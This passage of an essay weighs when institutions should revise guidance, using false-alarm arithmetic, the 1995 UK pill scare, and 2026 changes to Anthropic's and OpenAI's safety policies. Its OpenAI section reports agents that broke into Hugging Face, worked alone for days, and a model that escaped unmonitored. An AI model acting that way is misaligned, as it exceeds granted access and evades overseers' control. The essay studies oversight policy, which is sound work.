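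WHO's consultation on terminology illustrates both sides of this argument. It lasted from November 2021 to April 2024, and some of the experts still held what WHO calls "diametrically opposed positions" on the science. But the public health agencies of Africa, China, Europe and the United States all endorsed the new terms. Taking that long may be reasonable for vocabulary, but an estimate of what AI models can do would be badly outdated after 29 months of negotiation, even if everyone agreed on the text.

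A body of this kind could publish on a fixed date whether or not its members agree. It could print each serious dissent beside the main estimate and state what evidence would settle it. Governments using the assessment could then ask for a direct test of the disputed point without waiting for the two sides to agree. WHO let its experts record strong dissent and summarised the unresolved disagreements in an annex.

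## Deciding when a signal justifies changing the guidance

A failed forecast, an infected cat or a petition from 36 scientists can suggest that guidance is outdated, but an institution still has to decide whether to act on the signal. If it acts too readily, it will respond to false alarms, which are signals that sound guidance is outdated. Demanding more proof lengthens the detection delay, so outdated guidance stays in force for longer.

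Suppose an institution checks its guidance once a month. The check flags sound guidance 5% of the time and outdated guidance 50% of the time. The institution can act on a single flag or wait for several in a row.

| Flags in a row before acting | Average time to a false alarm | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 months | 2 months |
| Two | 35 years | 6 months |
| Three | about 700 years | 14 months |

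Waiting for a second flag triples the delay but makes false alarms 21 times rarer, which is often a reasonable trade-off. Waiting for a third adds eight months to guard against false alarms that are already very rare. These figures assume that each month's check is independent. Two readings from the same faulty instrument, such as the one at the South Pole ozone station in 1984, provide little more evidence than one.

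A better check improves both columns. If the check caught outdated guidance 80% of the time, two flags in a row would come in less than three months on average, with no more false alarms than before.

### The cost of each error

How much proof to demand depends on what each error costs. Let F be the cost of a needless revision, M the cost of leaving outdated guidance in force, and p the probability that the guidance is outdated. Revising has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because the money and effort are wasted only if the guidance was sound. Keeping the guidance has an expected cost of pM. Revising is therefore cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

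p > F / (F + M)

If keeping outdated guidance would do nine times as much harm as revising sound guidance, the institution should revise once the probability that the guidance is outdated passes 10%. If both mistakes would do equal harm, it should wait until the probability passes 50%.

An institution that follows this rule will often revise guidance that was still sound. Suppose it puts the probability that its guidance is outdated at 5%, and the monthly check above then flags the guidance. A flag is ten times as likely when guidance is outdated as when it is sound, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of 34%. With M at nine times F, the institution should revise, even though the guidance is probably still sound. A large number of needless revisions therefore doesn't by itself show that the policy was wrong.

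M covers only the harm done before the institution can decide again. Suppose outdated guidance would do 12F of harm over a year, spread evenly, and a decisive test result is due in a month. Waiting for the result risks one month of harm, so M equals F, and the institution should revise now only if the probability that the guidance is outdated is above 50%. Another study is nearly always due soon, so an institution that waits should name a date on which it will decide with whatever evidence it has.

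### Frequent checks and false alarms

Frequent checks detect outdated guidance sooner, but each one is another chance of a false alarm. If an institution runs 20 independent checks on sound guidance, each with a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The same applies if it checks 20 signposts once each.

The usual remedy is to make each check stricter. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in 20 checks at 5% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per check. Stricter checks also miss more outdated guidance. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, a check that used to catch outdated guidance half of the time now catches it 12% of the time, and the average delay rises from two months to eight. In this example, repeating a suspicious check works better than making every check stricter. Requiring two ordinary flags in a row gives a slightly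 lower chance of a false alarm over the same 20 checks, about 4%, and an average delay of six months.

### The contraceptive pill warning of 1995

On 18 October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned doctors and pharmacists about newer contraceptive pills containing the hormones desogestrel or gestodene. Women who took them were about twice as likely to get a blood clot in a vein as women on older pills. The committee advised doctors to move most patients to other brands and told women not to stop taking their pills before seeing a doctor.

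The committee relied on three studies that were still unpublished. All three pointed the same way, but none was a randomised trial. Doctors who thought the newer pills were safer might have given them to the women most at risk of clots, which would have made those pills look worse than they were.

The risk doubled but was still small, rising from about one woman in 7,000 each year to about two in 7,000. Clots of this kind kill one or two patients in 100. If a million women had switched to an older pill for a year, the change would have prevented about 140 clots and one to three deaths. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than either kind of pill.

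Many women heard the news before their doctors had received the letter, and some stopped taking the pill. A widely quoted estimate is that England and Wales had about 13,000 more abortions in the following year. Abortions had been falling before the warning, which supports a link between the two. But the number would be expected to fall again after a brief scare, and it did not in the next few years, so other causes may have contributed.

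Opinion on the decision remains divided. European regulators reviewed the same data within days and did not think it justified restricting the pills. The British authorities lifted their restriction in 1999, provided that doctors explained the extra risk. In 2002 a High Court judge rejected a claim against the manufacturers because he did not accept that the newer pills were riskier. Large studies since then have again found a higher risk with the newer pills, roughly 1.5 to 2 times that of the older ones. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses the case to argue that officials should state absolute risks, because "twice the risk" frightens people who would accept one extra case in 7,000.

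So the signal was probably right, and this is what makes the case awkward for the simple rule, which counts a revision as costly only when it was needless. Let R be the harm that a revision does even when the old guidance was outdated. The condition then becomes

p > F / (F + M − R)

With F at 1 and M at 9, the threshold is 10% if R is 0, 20% if R is 5, and 50% if R is 8. If R is as large as M, no amount of evidence justifies a revision in that form, and the institution has to find a less harmful way to make it. In 1995 the committee could have sent the letter a few days before the announcement and put the number of extra cases in its first sentence.

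### Revising at the first contrary evidence

After a case like WHO's long delay over airborne spread, it is natural to demand that institutions revise their guidance as soon as contrary evidence appears. The demand depends on four premises:

1. Contrary evidence makes it likely enough that the guidance is outdated.
2. Leaving outdated guidance in force does much more harm than a needless revision.
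3. Waiting for better evidence would cost more than the evidence is worth.
4. The institution can only revise the guidance or leave it alone.

Contrary evidence doesn't have to be right most of the time to justify a revision, because the probability required depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. The 34% above was more than enough when M was nine times F. But contrary findings vary widely in strength. A small study whose result any of twenty teams could have gotten by chance barely changes the probability, and an institution that treats it like a large trial will revise its guidance constantly.

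The comparison of harms is often sound for AI, because a catastrophe is irreversible, while a company can usually remove an unnecessary safeguard. It fails when people react badly to the revision itself, as with the pill. It also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each needless revision makes readers less inclined to follow the next one, which increases F.

Whether to wait for more evidence depends on how soon it will arrive and how urgent the decision is. Ministers have little reason to wait years for a trial that nobody has started, but taking a week to rerun a test of an AI model usually does little harm. During an attack on a hospital network, even a week could be too long.

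An institution has options besides keeping its guidance or replacing it. It can publish a notice of doubt, explaining that a conclusion is under review, why, and what users should do in the meantime. METR did this in May when it marked time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable but left its chart in place. An institution can also take a temporary precaution, such as restricting access to a model for a month, or revise only the part of the guidance that the new evidence affects.

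Steps like these make it worth acting at a lower probability that the guidance is outdated. Suppose outdated guidance causes 9 units of harm. A full revision prevents all 9 but causes 1 unit of harm if it is needless. A temporary precaution prevents 6 and causes 0.2 if it is needless. The precaution is the best choice once the probability passes about 3%, and the full revision becomes better above about 21%. If the only options were a full revision or nothing, the institution would do nothing until the probability reached 10%, then revise the guidance in full.

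Each of these steps has drawbacks, even when it is meant to be restrained, as the pill warning was. That warning told women to keep taking their pills until they had seen a doctor. Temporary measures also tend to last, and the restriction on those pills stayed in place for more than three years. A precaution should therefore lapse on a set date unless someone makes the case for renewing it.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

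AI developers write many of the safety rules they follow, so the company that judges a signal also bears the burden of acting on it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to add stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the company would temporarily pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

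Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Anthropic (2026) explains that the preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available by the end. Where Anthropic was unsure, it had added the safeguards, which is what the cost rule recommends when M is large.

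Anthropic also gave reasons unrelated to measurement. It said that governments had acted slowly and come to favour competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report which found that nobody can yet protect a model from theft by the most capable states. In place of the pledge, the company promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding.

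Williams and Freund give another argument for the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic into a very expensive pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. They also point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. But it turned a promise of stronger security against theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also dropped a threshold for models that could do the work of a junior researcher, leaving only a much higher one for models that would double the pace of AI progress.

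Williams and Freund worry that without the pledge Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. They became more positive after a closer look, particularly because they think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports make Anthropic more transparent, though both still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody will keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi describes a harsher reaction among outsiders, many of whom think Anthropic broke its word. In a second post, thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

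Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. He accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic's employees described the policy as binding.

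The trouble with the biological tests was new evidence that the old thresholds no longer worked. That was a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but not to drop the pause, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous needs at least as much caution as before. The case for dropping the pause rests on politics and competition. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

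That doesn't make the change dishonest. In 2023, Anthropic hoped that rivals and governments would take similar steps by the time the strictest safeguards were due. Several companies did adopt similar frameworks, but governments did much less than it had hoped, so one of the policy's assumptions had failed. This was real evidence about the drawbacks and benefits of a pause, but it gave no reason to think the models were any safer.

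### OpenAI tightens its rules

OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the changes include stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards during development and more computing power for research into how its models reason. The company had also paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the training runs it covers, and that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

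OpenAI said the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), although the breach looks like the obvious cause. OpenAI also pointed to Astra, an unreleased model that was approaching the "Critical" level for cyber attacks, at which its framework had committed it to pausing development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards.

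By November, the company had further tightened its precautions. It was training its frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before each new stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Critics doubted that OpenAI had followed its existing rules. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model rated "High" for cyber attacks, and safety experts said that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that these applied only to models with high cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that the agents in the July breach reportedly worked alone for days, which seems to meet even OpenAI's reading of the rule.

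Accounts also differ on who was applying the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for it, but OpenAI says the team still exists. California has since sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as accusing it of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The accusation is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and OpenAI's stricter rules don't show whether it is true.

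### Telling evidence from competition

The cost rule explains how a company and the public can disagree about a pause even if they agree on the evidence. Suppose a needless pause costs 1, and carrying on wrongly does harm worth 9, of which the company bears only 1. Society's threshold for pausing is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, while the company's is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If rivals carry on during the pause and its cost to the company doubles, the company's threshold rises to 67%, even though the danger is the same. An honest board could therefore see no reason to pause at a 30% risk, although that is well above society's threshold.

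Outsiders can check whether a change goes in the direction the new evidence supports, even if they can't know the board's motives. OpenAI clearly met this standard when it moved to stricter containment after an escape. Anthropic didn't meet it when it removed the pause, because the tests had become less able to show that its models were safe.

It also helps to ask what the company would do if its rivals had to follow the same rule. Anthropic has partly answered this by publishing its recommendations for the industry alongside its own commitments. The gap between the two lists roughly shows how much it has conceded to competitive pressure, though part of the gap is safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build.

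A change that costs the company money is better evidence of sincerity, but the cost can be hard to see. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7%, though investors may have been reacting to rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in code-breaking. On the same day OpenAI proposed common limits for the industry and cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause (*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Anews, 2026). A company would want such limits whether it had made a real sacrifice or wanted to slow its rivals.

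Setting triggers in advance helped in some of these cases. OpenAI had defined its Critical level before Astra existed, and reaching that level led to a pause and stronger safeguards before release. But the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the meaning of three words in the framework, which OpenAI itself interpreted. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that the framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones. A trigger only weakly restrains a company that can define it, decide whether it has been met and then withdraw it.

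Putting the pledge in writing still made its withdrawal visible, because critics could say exactly what Anthropic had given up. Outsiders can also follow later changes. Anthropic keeps dated versions of the policy, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or altered. Keeping up takes some effort, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

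No preset trigger prompted Anthropic's November delay, and the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident did either. A company can evidently slow down without having promised to, but it then also chooses how much. Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a new frontier model help improve its successors, and Anthropic adopted 14 days as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate today's systems from dangerous ones, in which case the 14-day waits would add 12 weeks in total. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the direction but thinks that making the risk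 very small would take many years of slower development.

Developers could make their triggers harder to abandon by making rules easier to tighten than to loosen. A stricter rule could apply at once, while a looser one could take effect only after 90 days and never cover a model already in training. The company would then have to decide to loosen a rule before it knew which model would benefit. Someone outside the company also needs to see the evidence. OpenAI has agreed to give four independent evaluators access to internal models and records. Each time a developer loosens a rule, a regulator could ask evaluators with that kind of access to report what the developer had newly learned about the risk.
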